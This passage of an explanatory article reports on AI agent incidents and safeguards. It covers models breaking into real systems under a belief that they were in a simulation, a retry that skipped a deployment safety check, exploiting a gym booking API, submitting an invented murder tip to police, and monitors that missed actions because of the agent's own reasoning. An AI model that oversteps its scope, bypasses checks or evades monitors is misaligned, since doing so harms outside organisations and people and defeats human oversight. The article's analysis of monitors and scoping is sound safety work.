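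The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic still believes that isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents, and the resampling results suggest that better judgement by the models could have limited the harm. The practical disagreement is over whether to rely on isolation or on the models' judgement next time.

The operational reading implies that developers should test the boundary before each run. But such testing can't help when an agent needs internet access for its task. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate exercise. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

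The other reading implies that developers should also train agents to doubt what they have been told about their surroundings. Many of Anthropic's training exercises are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right, which may make it too quick to assume the same elsewhere. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the website or program wasn't real.

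Training can reduce the problem. In some of Anthropic's exercises, the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early exercises of this kind and one without. It released the second because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a model trained with a wider range of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

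But nobody can confirm before a run that an agent will doubt its starting assumption as trained, the way an engineer can confirm that a connection is blocked. Too much doubt would also make an agent abandon legitimate work. Still, an agent that wrongly stops a simulated exercise only loses the developer a few hours of testing, while one that wrongly continues on the real internet harms outsiders. So even a 5 percent chance that the target is real should be enough to make the agent stop and ask.

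Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, initially over eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

### When the monitor makes the same assumption

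A false assumption can also spread from an agent to the system that monitors it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a model that reviews completed runs, on the first three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

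Hiding an agent's reasoning from a monitor isn't always better. The same monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because the model identified the harm in its written reasoning, which the recorded actions alone didn't make clear. A developer could run one monitor that sees the reasoning and another that doesn't, and examine any run that either flags.

Claude Code's automated reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations. Anthropic found that the reviewer would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's. The reviewer is instructed not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, and the research model's run looked unusually similar to an ordinary exercise. The reviewer may have accepted the same false premise as the agent without any persuasion from the agent.

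### When one permission covers something else

An agent can also start with a genuine permission and apply it to an action the person never approved. Anthropic describes several examples adapted from its internal log of incidents. A user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name from the list and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. In another example, a safety check stopped an agent from deploying software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

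In both cases, the user had approved a goal, and the agent filled in a missing detail and then acted as if the approval covered that too. The risk of a wrong guess grows over a long task. If an agent fills in five details and has an independent 95 percent chance of getting each one right, it has only a 77 percent chance of doing what the user wanted.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a possible case outside Anthropic. It reports that researchers at Aikido recreated an incident involving Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer who had asked an AI assistant to make a gym booking. They built an artificial booking application with two security flaws, and an assistant running Opus 4.6 exploited a flaw in nine of ten tests. Asking for a booking doesn't normally authorise an assistant to exploit weaknesses in the gym's software, although anything the user asked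 for later in the conversation would also matter.

Instructions that list only what is forbidden leave even more for the agent to fill in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October's review in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool.

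Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved murder. It made up a witness's account and submitted it as a tip through a Philadelphia police form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

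The model's starting set therefore included everything that Anthropic hadn't thought to forbid, on pages that nobody had examined beforehand. A list of permitted actions, such as reading pages and following links, would have excluded the form even if nobody had foreseen a police tip line.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the break-ins. The police flagged the false tip as spam and didn't pass it on for investigation. A more convincing tip might have taken up detectives' time or cast suspicion on someone.

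### When a helper takes its instructions as authority

Coding agents often give part of a job to a helper, a second agent with its own instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why some tests are failing. The agent decides that an old database is the cause and tells a helper to delete it. The user never mentioned deleting anything, but the helper has received a direct order.

According to Anthropic, a reviewer watching only the helper could miss that the main agent chose the task and the user didn't. In the helper's record, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over, while the task's origin is still visible.

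A second check happens when the helper finishes, because hidden instructions in something it read may have redirected it. The reviewer examines everything the helper did and, if it finds a problem, attaches a warning to the results. The warning may keep the main agent from relying on those results, but it doesn't undo the helper's actions.

Anthropic's account describes a design weakness but reports no harm from it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier model Mythos Preview, gives a rough idea of how often helpers are involved in permission problems. Anthropic's monitoring found "subagent permission escalation" in less than 0.01 percent of the model's responses, so a million responses could include almost 100 cases.

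An agent can also pass an assumption to itself. When a run becomes too long for the model to process, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. This happened twice to Mythos 5. After the first summary, it almost never acknowledged possible real-world harm when the researchers asked. After the second, it did so in about 40 percent of answers, and later in about 30 percent. Anthropic hasn't explained these changes, but an agent that works from a summary can reconsider only the evidence in the summary.

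### What limited the damage, and what could have

PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, which limited the number of computers that installed it. The affected organisations had not detected the break-ins when Anthropic contacted them.

Anthropic was slow to find the incidents. The earliest was in January, but the company began looking in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs and found three incidents within a day, but missed some runs with internet access. It discovered the January incident in August, while collecting records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe. The police tip went unnoticed for 72 days, from 18 July to 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit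 Anything Destructive* (2026).

Each break-in involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a review the following week would have come too late to stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that works during the run. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them with these incidents in mind, so they may do less well on a different kind of failure.

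Such a monitor doesn't have to determine whether the internet is real. If the developer has declared that there is no internet access and a connection succeeds, one of the starting assumptions is false, and the run should stop until someone finds out which one.

The wording of an instruction can also give an agent a false assumption. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state which targets and actions are in scope, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the first instruction still applies, but the second statement is false and may lead the agent to conclude that whatever it reaches must be simulated. But Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder only three turns old, so software outside the model should enforce the scope as well.

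Agents also need a way to stop when a task is impossible. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for a solution elsewhere. The early Opus 4.6 model recognised that its task had become impossible, but the command for ending the run didn't work because of a configuration error. When the researchers gave the internal research model a working way to end the run and promised not to penalise it for stopping, it abandoned the task in every continuation that started from the point where its target disappeared.

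Ending an agent's run doesn't cancel the access it gained by acting on a false assumption. Removing the package from PyPI prevented new installations, but the security company's leaked credentials would have kept working until someone told the company about the leak and it replaced them. On 27 July, three days after identifying the first three incidents, Anthropic notified the affected organisations it could reach. A developer who withdraws an agent's permission also has to stop its helpers and cancel any credentials it has passed on.
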